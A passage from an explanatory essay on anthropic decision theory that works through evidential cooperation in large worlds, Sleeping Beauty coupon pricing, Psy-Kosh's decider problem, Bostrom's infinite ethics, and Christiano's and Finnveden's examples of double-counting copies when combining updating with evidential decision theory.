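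A commenter replied that two agents should belong to one class if their goals never conflict or if they descend from a common ancestor, as clones do, regardless of what anyone observes. The class determines only whose decisions are linked, and we have to decide separately how to weigh the members' payoffs. The commenter argued that if there is even a tiny chance of more than one class, the problem belongs to game theory and not to decision theory.

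This rule puts Alice and Bob in separate classes, which seems right, but the post's author objected that it could also merge too many people. If merely possible people count, someone who has your experiences, forgets them and then has a stranger's would link you to that stranger, and similar chains could link almost anyone. The commenter then required that agents be certain to share an ancestor, but conceded that this separates a pair with a 99% chance of sharing one, and defended the rule only for simplified problems.

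### Cooperation across a large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies these ideas to agents who can never meet. It starts from the view that we probably live in a very large universe, with many civilisations too far away to affect us. Some of their members may reason much as we do but have different values. If we give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld concludes that we should promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection.

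Like the twins, the agents don't have to check what the others did. *Invitation to comment on a draft*, a forum post that announced Oesterheld's paper, explains that X may have a reason to help Y even if Y can never help X, because helping gives X evidence that others who could help X will do so, if they are in a similar position and think about it in a similar way.

In Treutlein's model there are n players, each in a separate part of the universe. Each has a type, which covers both values and circumstances. Treutlein assumes that the value produced in different parts of the universe adds up. That suits someone who cares about total welfare but not someone who cares about average welfare. The expected utility of a player of type t is then

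u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

Here u(t′, t) is the value that a player of type t′ produces for type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any given other player being of type t′. The sum runs over all types, including t. When n is large, what you produce in your own part of the universe hardly matters compared with what all the others produce.

Suppose there are two types of player with different values, and a player who compromises produces 10 more for the other type and 1 less for her own. You think three quarters of the other players share your values. If everyone compromises, you gain 10 from a quarter of the players and lose 1 from the rest, an average gain of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 per player. You gain on average as long as more than one player in eleven is of the other type. You can't gain if everyone shares your values, because there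 is nobody to trade with.

Compromising can be worthwhile even when the correlation is much weaker than it is between copies. Suppose your compromising raises the chance that each other player compromises by only g. Your expected gain is then 1.75 × g × (n − 1) − 1. With a billion other players, this is positive even if g is one in a billion, because the small changes in probability add up, as with the million strangers.

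But g may differ between the two types. People who share your values probably resemble you in other ways too, so your choice may be stronger evidence about them than about people with other values. If the figure is g for the other type and h for your own, compromising pays in a large universe only if 2.5g is greater than 0.75h, so g must be more than 30% of h. If your choice is good evidence only about people who share your values, compromising is evidence that they will all sacrifice something for people with other values who do nothing in return.

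Treutlein sets aside the question of how to tell whether different agents' decisions depend on each other. The model uses dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a belief about everyone's actions, and each player's action has the best expected result given that she takes it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one example. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium without cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The concept therefore allows ECL, but it also allows many other outcomes and gives no reason to expect any particular one.

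Working out the correlation is also partly circular. To judge what a similar agent will do if you compromise, you have to predict its reasoning while it is trying to predict yours. Treutlein accepts that you can't fix your beliefs about the other agent before choosing, because you are already making choices while you form those beliefs. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, gave this as one reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans. The doubt seems reasonable. The large number of players makes up for a weak correlation only if that correlation is positive and not too heavily concentrated among people who share your values, and nobody has measured either.

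### One agent in many places, or many agents who agree

If your copies always do what you do, you could think of them as parts of yourself. One proposal from an online discussion of EDT is to identify with every object that is perfectly correlated with you. The wording would need to be narrower, because it also covers a perfect predictor's written prediction, which is perfectly correlated with your choice but doesn't decide anything.

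DiGiovanni, who wrote *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, rejects this kind of identification. In the discussion below that essay, DiGiovanni accepts that you can infer from your own deliberation what other physical systems are probably doing, but sees no reason for you to think of yourself as the same agent. DiGiovanni argued elsewhere that a copy of you isn't you unless you assume from the start that you are an algorithm rather than one particular thing that runs it.

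DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Brian Hedden in support. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed before, and that your beliefs about your own past or future opinions should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's. In one of his examples, a teletransporter in New York destroys a traveller and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the traveller, but Hedden argues that we can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence without settling that question.

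In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni applies the idea to choices. You today and you tomorrow are two decision-makers who may need to coordinate, as two people might. Today's you can bind tomorrow's you, for example by making a real commitment, but merely intending to do something doesn't oblige tomorrow's you to do it.

Hedden's argument doesn't clearly favour either side, though. If questions of identity make no difference to what is rational, "she isn't me" is no reason to ignore the evidence your choice gives you about your copy. DiGiovanni doesn't ignore that evidence, and finds EDT the most appealing decision theory. Counting agents may not settle the matter either. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden proposes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. On such a view, each twin could be an agent, and so could the pair.

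You can regard yourself as a computation that runs in several places and ask what the computation causes, or as one physical agent and ask what would be true everywhere if you chose a certain act. Drescher thinks these can be two ways of stating one theory, but prefers the second for players who are merely similar. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma between Drescher and another decision theorist, the two might share enough reasoning for both to cooperate. But Drescher wants points for Drescher, and that preference is not part of the reasoning they share. Each player can then conclude from the game that they will act together, without first assuming that they are the same agent.

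Identical twins who follow EDT make the same choice under either description. A twin compares 9 with 0 whether she sees herself as one of two correlated agents or as both. Under CDT, the choice depends on the description. A twin who sees herself as one physical agent declines, as before, but a twin who sees herself as the computation running in both rooms cooperates, because her choice then causes both acts.

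The second description also handles imperfect correlation better, because EDT can use the same kind of calculation for an agent who matches you 99% of the time and one who matches you 60% of the time. Identification is all-or-nothing, so someone who identifies only with perfect correlates has to treat even the 99% match as a separate agent.

Which agents you count as instances of yourself can also affect which worlds you think might be real. In an example from the forum essay *Naturalized induction*, pressing a button produces 1 unit of utility in world 1 and −50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 is one too, either world could be real. At even odds, pressing has an expected utility of −24.5, so you shouldn't press. If the agent in world 2 isn't an instance of you, you aren't in that world, so it can't be the real one and pressing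 is safe. *Naturalized induction* expresses doubt that there is an objective fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. If there is no such fact, there may be no fact about whether pressing is safe.

The two descriptions also lead to different choices when the players' interests conflict. Suppose you and a stranger are certain to give the same answer to an offer. If you both say yes, you lose 2 and she gains 10. If you regard yourself as both players, you say yes, because you count both amounts and gain 8 overall. If you are one of two correlated agents and care only about yourself, you say no. The correlation is perfect in both cases, so it doesn't determine whose gains you should count.

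## Whose payoffs count, and how to credit a decision that many agents share

How much Sleeping Beauty should pay for a bet can depend on whether she counts the money she gains or loses at her other waking as well as at this one. Armstrong shows this with an example in which, each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys each time, she ends up with one coupon if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. The seller is an unconscious machine, so she doesn't have to consider its welfare.

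### The price of a coupon

If Beauty adds up the gains from all her wakings, she is in the same position as the agents who were raising money for a shared cause. Her expected gain is 1 − 1.5x pounds, so she should buy at any price x below £2/3.

Now suppose she cares about the average gain across her wakings. Two equal gains of 1 − x average to 1 − x, so the expected value of buying is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, and she should pay at most £1/2. Both prices come from the coin's ordinary chance of 1/2, yet the first is what a thirder would pay for a single coupon and the second is what a halfer would.

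Selfish copies are harder to handle. Two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" want different things if they come from different countries. Two selfish Beauties likewise share the thought "everything to me", but each wants the money for herself. To tell them apart, Armstrong calls one Sleeping Beauty and the other Snow White. Both exist if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, only one does, and it is equally likely to be either.

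Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about the person with her own body, so a world that contains only Snow White has no value for her either way. A psychologically selfish one also ignores Snow White when both exist, but in a world with only one of them she cares about that one, whichever it is, because that person has her mind. From Sleeping Beauty's point of view, buying is worth the following:

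| What she cares about | Heads, only she exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Expected value | Top price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 1 − 1.5x | 66.7p |
| Average gain | −x | −x | 1 − x | 0.5 − x | 50p |
| Herself, physically | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 0.5 − 0.75x | 66.7p |
| Herself, psychologically | −x | −x | 1 − x | 0.5 − x | 50p |

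The two selfish agents agree about tails, where each counts only her own coupon, but disagree about heads. The physically selfish agent ignores half the cases in which somebody loses £x, so she will pay more.

Armstrong derives the first two prices from what Beauty would want on Sunday, when she can commit her later selves to a policy. Selfish copies have different goals, so this method doesn't cover them. For them Armstrong adds the principle that agents should choose the same way in two situations if the situations offer the same linked decisions and each decision gives each agent the same utility in both. The psychologically selfish agent's utilities are identical to the averaging agent's. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is half that of the agent who adds up all the gains, and halving every utility changes no decision. A causal theorist can object that this principle assumes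 links between decisions matter. Armstrong answers that selfish agents would all want everyone to follow the principle, so they can think of it as a deal.

The halving does matter to someone with mixed motives. If Beauty gives equal weight to the total and to her psychologically selfish interests, she adds 1 − 1.5x to 0.5 − x, so she will pay up to 60p. If she mixes the two kinds of selfishness equally, she will pay only up to about 57p.

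Ordinary life gives us no reason to prefer one kind of selfishness over the other, because the two differ only when someone might have existed in another's place. One argument for the psychological kind is that you would hardly treat a friend differently after learning that she was a perfect copy of someone who never existed. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, because selfish agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

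Some definitions are also incoherent. In an online discussion, a participant described an agent who averages over everyone she might be and ignores any world in which she doesn't exist. Before she learns her name, she will pay up to 50p. If she learns that she is Snow White, she ignores the heads world that contains only Sleeping Beauty and will pay up to 66.7p. Her price rises to the same amount if she learns that she is Sleeping Beauty. She therefore knows in advance that learning her name will raise her price, whichever name it is. Her rule combines averaging over people, which is a way of assigning value, with discarding worlds, which is a way of updating on evidence.

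### Counting people who buy nothing

So far the averaging agent has averaged only over her own copies. Suppose she also cares about Ω other people, none of whom buys a coupon. There are then 1 + Ω people if the coin landed heads and 2 + Ω if it landed tails. Buying lowers the average by x/(1 + Ω) on heads and raises it by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) on tails. Both outcomes are equally likely, so she breaks even when the two amounts are equal:

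2(1 − x)(1 + Ω) = x(2 + Ω), which gives x = (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω)

| Other people she counts (Ω) | Top price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50p |
| 1 | 57.1p |
| 10 | 64.7p |
| 100 | 66.4p |
| Very many | just under 66.7p |

In a large population, two more people hardly change the number she divides by, so raising the average is effectively the same as raising the total.

Armstrong compares this with how SSA's answers depend on the reference class. If Beauty's class contains her wakings and Ω observers who know that they aren't her, her wakings make up 1/(1 + Ω) of the class on heads and 2/(2 + Ω) on tails, so her probability of tails is (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). Widening this class therefore changes her probability exactly as much as widening the population she cares about changes her price.

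This makes the choice of class look less mysterious but doesn't justify it. If Beauty averages over everyone, she should pay more for a coupon after discovering a distant village, although her purchase can't affect anybody there. Caring about averages is known to have odd results like this, and a person might accept them as part of her values. It is harder to accept that the village should change her beliefs about a coin. When she has nothing to buy and only wants to know how the coin landed, the parallel doesn't help her choose a class.

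### Ten people and one coin

The coupon case might suggest that all these difficulties come from copies and amnesia. A forum user called Psy-Kosh devised a problem that has neither, which the essay *solve psykoshs nonanthropic problem* restates. Ten people who want to help the same charity go into separate rooms, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter makes one of them, chosen at random, a decider. On tails, nine of them become deciders. Everyone learns their own role and nobody else's. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the charity receives:

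| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | nothing |

If the ten can agree on a policy beforehand, yea is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1,000 = $550 and nay is worth $700, so they should agree on nay.

Suppose you learn that you are a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so you should be 90% confident of tails. If all the deciders choose alike, yea now seems worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, against $700 for nay. Every decider can reason this way, whichever way the coin landed. If they all choose yea as a result, they lower the charity's expected income by $150.

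The 90% is not the mistake. You know who you are throughout, and if you played the game many times, the coin would have landed tails in about nine in ten of the games that made you a decider. Several commenters instead blamed the assumption that the other deciders will do as you do. If you treat their answers as fixed, the charity can expect the following:

| The other deciders, if there are any | You say yea | You say nay |
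|---|---|---|
| Say yea | $910 | $70 |
| Say nay | $10 | $700 |

A CDT follower who trusts the others to keep the agreement will therefore say nay. But if she expects them to say yea, she should say yea too, so CDT doesn't rule out the worse policy. The conflict with the plan is greatest for an EDT follower who is sure everyone will match her, because she compares $910 with $700.

Another commenter pointed to the games in which you are not a decider. In those games you should be 90% confident of heads, so a policy of saying yea is worth only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. You are a decider half the time, so the policy's overall value is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550. A decider who looks only at the $910 ignores what the same policy yields when she is not a decider. One defender of yea replied that nay is worth only $350 to you, since you are a decider only half the time.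 This reply leaves out the $700 that the charity still gets when others decide.

### Total or divided credit

A different repair keeps the 90% probability of tails and changes how much of the result you take credit for. On tails you are one of nine people who bring about the donation, so you take credit for a ninth of it. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so nay wins again. A commenter on *solve psykoshs nonanthropic problem* gave these sums a literal meaning by imagining that the deciders split the money equally and each passes on her share.

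If the deciders all choose alike, dividing the credit always brings a decider back to the policy that was best beforehand. Her updated probability for a world is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the number of deciders in it. Dividing the payoff by that number cancels the multiplication, so each policy's expected payoff is its original value divided by the expected number of deciders. The expected number here is five, so $550 becomes $110 and $700 becomes $140.

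Taking full credit is right if each decider's answer triggers a separate donation, worth $1,000 for yea on tails, $100 for yea on heads and $700 for nay either way. Before the roles are known, yea is then worth 1/2 × 9,000 + 1/2 × 100 = $4,550 and nay is worth 1/2 × 6,300 + 1/2 × 700 = $3,500. Dividing both by five gives 910 and 700, so the decider's original sum was correct for a game in which nine deciders produce nine donations. In Psy-Kosh's game, they produce only one. A commenter made the same distinction for Sleeping Beauty, saying that 1/3 works as a betting probability if each waking's bet pays out separately, and 1/2 works if the wakings share one payout.

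It is less clear whether dividing the credit is more than a trick for getting the right answer. It is plainly correct in a variant where, if there are nine deciders, the experimenter picks one at random and uses only her answer. The probability that the coin landed tails and your answer is used is then 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and the probability that it landed heads and your answer is used is also 0.1. By ordinary causal reasoning, saying yea contributes an expected 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and saying nay contributes $140. In the original game, however, each of the nine can ruin the donation alone, and it is hard to see in what sense each causes only a ninth of it.

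Defenders of division compare this with ten people who must vote unanimously to pass a policy that benefits them all. If they are certain to vote alike, it seems to make no difference whether the rules require unanimity or let each vote bring about a tenth of the policy. An opponent replied that decision theory is about achieving your goals, not about how much praise or blame you deserve, so responsibility shouldn't come into it. This reply has some force, because a decider who wants the charity to have more money cares about the whole increase. Anyone who says she should count only a ninth of it needs a reason other than the result this gives.

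Anyone who divides the credit for a decision must also decide which agents share it. The same opponent argued that the agents who take part in the linked decision should share it, even if they can tell themselves apart. Psy-Kosh's problem supports this. If the deciders know their own names, only you have exactly your evidence, so dividing by the size of your minimal reference class leaves the $910 unchanged. Dividing by the number of deciders instead gives $110.

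Psy-Kosh was rewriting an older forum puzzle about copies. A computer looks up a distant binary digit of pi that nobody involved knows. If it is 1, the experimenter makes 18 copies of you in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is 0, the experimenter makes two in green rooms and 18 in red. If all the copies in green rooms agree to it, the experimenter gives $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red room. You care about all the copies equally. Before you wake, the expected total from agreeing is 1/2 × (18 − 6) + 1/2 × (2 − 54) = −$20. After you wake in a green room, you are 90% confident that the digit is 1, so the expected total becomes 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60.

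The conflict doesn't depend on whose welfare you add up, though the puzzle's inventor at first suspected that the error lay in counting the gains of the copies in green rooms as well as the chance of being one of them. If the copies care only about paperclips, and their agreement creates one paperclip in the first case and destroys three in the second, agreeing is worth −1 beforehand and 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 in a green room. Dividing the credit by 18 in the first case and by two in the second turns the +0.6 into 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1, which again favours refusing. Bostrom reportedly suggested this remedy in conversation, and the inventor disliked it.

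The inventor took the puzzle as a reason not to update on evidence about which observer you are. Psy-Kosh's version weakens that conclusion, because learning that you are a decider is ordinary evidence, like drawing a green marble from one of two bags. If the conflict is a reason to stop updating, that reason applies to ordinary evidence too. Some commenters accepted this. The forum essay *SUDT* argues that Psy-Kosh's problem is a type of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a predictor asks you to pay after you lose a coin toss, and would have rewarded you if you had won, but only if you are someone who pays after losing. In both cases the best policy has you give something up in your actual situation for the sake of one you are not in. One commenter thought that yea and nay were each right at the time of asking, at least for someone who cares far more about what happens in her own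 world than about what might have happened.

### Whether you must bet for the whole class

In his betting argument about the prisoners, Bostrom judges a bet by the winnings of the whole class, though a prisoner may care only about his own. An easy reply seems to be that if you can't tell which member of the class you are, you can't favour yourself, so the best you can do is maximise the winnings of everyone you might be.

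Adlam (2024) rejects this reply in *Against Self-Location*. Adlam's argument is about what the paper calls pure self-locating uncertainty, where several observers with identical experiences exist in the same world and you don't know which of them you are. Not knowing what time you woke up is usually different, because you woke at only one time and facts about your body determine which, so you have something to estimate. In a pure case, you could know every physical fact about the world and still not know which observer you are.

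Suppose five copies of you sleep for a year. Experimenters randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each copy in proportion to her number, so they wake with different masses. Each copy bets on what her own number is before she can notice her size. They will all make the same bet. If they want as many winners as possible, they should bet on 1, because two of them have that number. But they might instead value each win in proportion to the winner's mass. Betting on 10 would then be better than betting on 1 if the copy with the number 10 weighs more than twice as much as a copy with the number 1. Caring about mass is strange, but their ignorance doesn't rule it out.

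Adlam gives a more realistic example, the Boltzmann brain, a brain assembled by random motions of matter, usually for only a moment. Some physical theories predict that, among observers having exactly your current experiences, Boltzmann brains far outnumber ordinary people. To maximise the number of winning bets in this class, you would bet that you are a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain won't last long enough to spend its winnings, so you could reasonably ignore them and bet that you are an ordinary person.

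The copies can maximise any weighted sum of winnings, c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is what copy i wins and cᵢ is how much they care about it. They then bet as if the probability of being copy i were cᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. If the weights are the five copies' masses, and these are in proportion to their numbers, they bet as if 10 had a probability of 10/18, or 56%. With equal weights, they bet as if 1 had a probability of 40%. The weights can be anything except negative, because negative weights would lead the copies to accept bets that make all of them lose. Adlam concludes that in pure cases such probabilities express what we care about, so practical rationality can't dictate them.

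With a loaded die, by contrast, you have to find out how often each face comes up, even if your goal is to win as much money as possible. Bostrom tried to supply something similar for the prisoners by imagining that one of them bets repeatedly. Adlam replies that to follow the same prisoner from one round to the next, we would need a way to identify him other than by his cell, and then his uncertainty would no longer be pure.

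The argument succeeds against the easy reply, because being unable to favour yourself doesn't commit you to weighting everyone equally. It is less decisive against a copy who wants to win her own bet, because caring about mass only replaces one goal for the group with another. She could say that she has no reason to think she is one copy rather than another, give each a probability of 1/5, and bet on 1 for purely selfish reasons. Adlam answers with a separate argument that no principle of reason requires equal probabilities in such cases, and betting alone can't settle that dispute.

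The argument also doesn't remove the conflict in Psy-Kosh's problem. The deciders there know who they are, and they can check the 90% against experience. They also all want the same thing, so they can't settle whether to say yea or nay by choosing how to weight different people's winnings.

### Infinitely many copies

Adding up or averaging a class's gains assumes that the class is finite, but current cosmology suggests that the universe may well be infinite. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) asks what would happen to moral theories that add up value if the universe contained infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones.

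The total would be undefined. Suppose there are infinitely many happy lives, each worth +1, and infinitely many unhappy lives, each worth −1. The running total rises without limit if you count two happy lives for each unhappy one, but falls without limit if you count two unhappy lives for each happy one. Saving a child leaves the total undefined. It doesn't change the average either, because one life makes no difference to an average over infinitely many. It then seems not to matter what anybody does, a result that Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

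One remedy Bostrom considers is to evaluate the acts of a whole class of agents together. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many exact copies of you, and Bostrom writes "YOU" in capitals for all of them taken as one. Although each copy saves at most a few people, YOU can save infinitely many. EDT supports this approach because your decision to save a drowning child is evidence that your copies are saving children in the same situation elsewhere. Causal theorists will not treat that evidence as a reason to act, but they could still adopt the approach as a moral principle.

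This remedy fails on its own, because even infinitely many rescues leave an undefined total undefined. Bostrom therefore combines it with a rule that ranks worlds by value density, roughly the amount of value per unit of space and time. If there is one copy of you in every region of a certain size, and each saves one life, the density rises by one life per region. One person acting alone could not change the density at all, so the density rule helps only if the actions of the whole class are counted together.

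The copies must also be spread fairly evenly. Suppose the regions of a universe are numbered in order of distance, and your copies live only in regions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. There are infinitely many copies, but only 11 in the first 1,024 regions and 21 in the first million or so. Their share of the regions falls towards zero as more regions are counted, so YOU would save infinitely many lives without changing the density.

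Density also makes the value of a world depend on where people are. If happy and unhappy lives alternate along a line, the density is zero. Rearranging the same lives so that two happy ones come before each unhappy one raises the density to a third of a unit per life, although nobody is better off. Bostrom considers this contrary to the spirit of theories that add up value, in which a world's value is supposed to depend on how well lives go and not on their location.

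Another difficulty is what Bostrom calls fanaticism. If infinite value counts for more than any finite amount, the slightest chance of affecting it outweighs every ordinary consideration. You might have to devote your life to the remote possibility that our descendants will learn to create infinitely many people. Treating your copies as one agent helps because saving the drowning child now then has infinite stakes too. Your decision is much more strongly linked to those stakes than to anything those descendants might do, so the ordinary reason to save the child outweighs the remote possibility.

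That advantage disappears if some infinities can outrank others, because a far-fetched story can then involve a larger one. Bostrom's combined theory therefore has to ignore worlds with these larger infinities. Ignoring possible worlds can distort ordinary decisions. Bostrom's example is a research council that ignores every infinite world and must choose between funding a theory on which the universe is infinite and a slightly weaker proposal on which it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good, but the council ignores the worlds where the first theory is true, so it picks the weaker proposal. Ignoring only the larger infinities makes such mistakes rarer, but Bostrom still lists them among the drawbacks.

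Armstrong is more optimistic about infinite numbers of agents. SIA and SSA both break down when there are infinitely many observers, and SIA already fails if the expected number is infinite. Armstrong says anthropic decision theory works as usual if the agents have bounded utilities or finitely many options. Bounded utilities do avoid the paralysis, but an agent who adds up everyone's welfare has unbounded utility. Having finitely many options doesn't help her either. If her only options are to save the child or walk on, and total welfare is undefined under both, she can't use it to rank them.

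## Combining beliefs and choices without counting copies twice

Someone who has decided whose gains to count can still count the same people twice. The number of copies can affect her beliefs, because she may think a world is more likely if it contains more people in her position. It can also affect her choice, because her decision determines what all of them do, so more is at stake in a world with more of them. Either step can be reasonable alone, but together they can lead her to accept bets that lose money for the group as a whole.

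### The calculator bet

The AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this with a bet about arithmetic. You are 50% confident of a mathematical statement X, and you check it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random. It shows "true", so you become 99% confident. Someone then offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. A lone bettor's expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000 − 0.99 × $1 = $9.01, so they should refuse.

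Now suppose the universe is so large that N copies of you are checking X on calculators of their own, and you care about the total they win. Everyone whose calculator shows "true" gets the same offer and decides as you do. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and by betting they win $0.99N. If X is false, only 0.01N copies see "true", and by betting they lose $10N. You are 99% confident of X, so under EDT betting is worth

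0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = +0.88N

and you accept. Yet before anyone touched a calculator, the policy of betting on "true" was worth

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N = −4.5N

Replacing the $1,000 loss with a variable loss L shows the odds each calculation implies. In the first, you bet whenever 0.01 × 0.01 × L is less than 0.99 × 0.99, so you would risk up to $9,801 to win $1. In the second, you bet whenever 0.5 × 0.01 × L is less than 0.5 × 0.99, so you would risk up to $99. The calculator's answer favours X by 99 to 1, and the first limit is 99 squared because that calculation uses the answer twice.

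This happens only if X is true for every copy or for none. If each copy were betting on her own coin toss, with a 99% reliable report of how it landed, about half the copies would see "heads" and 99% of those would be right, regardless of how your own coin landed. You could learn nothing about your coin from the number of bettors, and you would refuse the bet. You would also refuse if you cared only about your own winnings, because your calculation would then be the same as the lone bettor's.

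### Where the number of copies belongs

Let D again be the number of observers in a world who have exactly your evidence. If each of them bets and each bet pays out separately, a policy's value beforehand gives every world a weight of its prior probability times D. The number of copies should therefore enter once. Whether it does depends on how you combine a rule for beliefs with a decision theory:

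| | EDT (you count all D bets) | CDT (you count only your own bet) |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | D × D | D × 1 |
| SSA with the minimal class, when D is at least 1 | 1 × D | 1 × 1 |

Ordinary updating on the calculator's answer belongs in the top row. So does SSA with all N copies in the class, because N is the same whether or not X is true. The bottom right-hand combination, the minimal class with CDT, doesn't count the copies at all. In a huge universe, somebody's calculator shows "true" whether or not X is true, so someone using the minimal class stays at 50%. If she follows CDT, she bets only at even odds, as though she had no calculator.

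The minimal class also works with EDT in a small universe, where there may be nobody with your evidence. You multiply a world's prior by the chance that D is at least 1, and EDT multiplies it again by the expected number of copies given that there is at least one. These two factors multiply to give the expected number of copies. For a lone bettor, that number is 0.99 if X is true and 0.01 if X is false, which gives the ordinary odds of 99 to 1.

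The extra factor can cause errors even when the payoffs from separate bets are not added together. In Psy-Kosh's game, all the deciders together produced a single donation, yet the extra factor made yea look worth $910 instead of $550.

### Two ways to remove the extra factor

Christiano proposes applying EDT without updating first. You keep the prior of 50% and ask what happens if everyone with your evidence bets. The expected total is −4.5N, so you refuse. The calculator still matters. You would accept odds of up to 99 to 1, because 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true as if it is false. Your 99% confidence then describes the odds that come out of the calculation and is not an input to it. Christiano argues that the usual arguments for updating concern which bets to accept, or how many observers in each possible world would see what you see. They don't show that an impartial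 agent should start from updated beliefs when she adds up the results for all her copies.

Many people will find it hard to say that X is still only 50% likely after a reliable calculator has confirmed it. It is also unclear what giving up updating rules out. One reader asked whether someone who gives it up may still change her mind by learning more mathematics or thinking of a new hypothesis. DiGiovanni instead defends updating together with EDT.

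A rival remedy keeps your 99% confidence in X but links your decision to those of more copies. Copies who saw "false" reason just as you do, so if they can bet against X on the same terms, your decision is linked to theirs too. Whether X is true or false, 0.99N copies then win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, a total of −9.01N. Your confidence in X no longer affects the total, and you again accept odds of up to 99 to 1. But the remedy fails if the bookmaker approaches only the copies who saw "true", because the others then have nothing to win or lose and the expected total returns to +0.88N.

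One commenter defended accepting the original bet because, if X is true, the copies with faulty calculators don't bet, so nobody in that world loses. The commenter thought the larger sum includes this advantage. The advantage is real, but the calculation from the prior already includes it, since it counts 0.99N winners and no losers when X is true.

Another commenter suggested that identical reinforcement learners, AI systems that repeat whatever has earned them reward, could learn to make the same error if each were rewarded for the group's total. Many more of them would be betting in the rounds the group won than in the rounds it lost, so on balance they would learn to bet even though betting lost money overall.

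### Copies made to order

In the calculator bet, you can't control how many copies see "true". Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, described an agent that can change that number. The agent wants only to increase the money that a charity receives. It can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. The ticket is worth $1 on average, so the agent should donate.

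But the agent can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind. It considers a policy called "buy and copy", under which it buys the ticket and, if it wins, creates 1,000 copies that have the evidence it has now. There would then be 1,001 agents with that evidence if the ticket wins and one if it loses. Given this policy, SIA makes the probability of winning

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 91%

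An agent that combines SIA with EDT therefore values the ticket at about $91 and buys it.

The copies add nothing to the donation and only raise the agent's confidence that it has won, much as John's dollar bought more red lights without changing how the kidnappers' coin had landed. With the minimal class, the probability of winning stays at 1%, because at least one agent has this evidence either way. An agent that follows CDT also refuses. If it is the original, it would pay $10 for a ticket worth $1, and if it is a copy, the winning ticket has already been bought and its choice can't change that.

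Under SIA, Adam doesn't conclude that planning a large family would bring him a deer, because the descendants in his plan would know they weren't the first pair. SIA doesn't rule out a similar conclusion for Finnveden's agent, because the agent's copies can't tell that they are copies.

### Halfers, thirders and the price of a coupon

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that causal decision theorists should be thirders about Sleeping Beauty and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Armstrong's coupon, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails, shows why. For a Beauty who adds up the gains from all her wakings, the best policy judged on Sunday is to buy at any price up to 66.7p. Once awake and offered a coupon for £x, she would calculate as follows:

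| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x, so up to 80p | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x, so up to 66.7p |
| Halfer | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so up to 66.7p | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so up to 50p |

At a price of 75p, a thirder who follows EDT buys and loses an average of 12.5p per experiment. At 60p, a halfer who follows CDT refuses and misses an average gain of 10p. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT buy at the same prices, so nobody could tell them apart from these bets on the coin.

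Briggs reaches the pairings through Dutch books and through scoring rules, which measure how far beliefs are from the truth. Briggs also finds one advantage for thirders that doesn't depend on scoring. Adding irrelevant detail to the description of Beauty's situation can greatly change a halfer's answer, but it doesn't change a thirder's. Neal's fly on the wall is such a detail, and it turns a user of the minimal class into a thirder, or very nearly one.

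Whether the fly changes the top price a follower of EDT will pay depends on which wakings she thinks her choice is linked to. If she thinks it is linked only to wakings that match hers in every detail, she hardly ever has a second bet to count, and her top price stays at 66.7p. But the direction of a fly has no bearing on whether to buy a coupon, so she has good reason to expect her other waking to decide as she does. Her beliefs are now a thirder's, so if she also counts that waking's coupon, her price rises to 80p. Critics have built Dutch books on cases like this.

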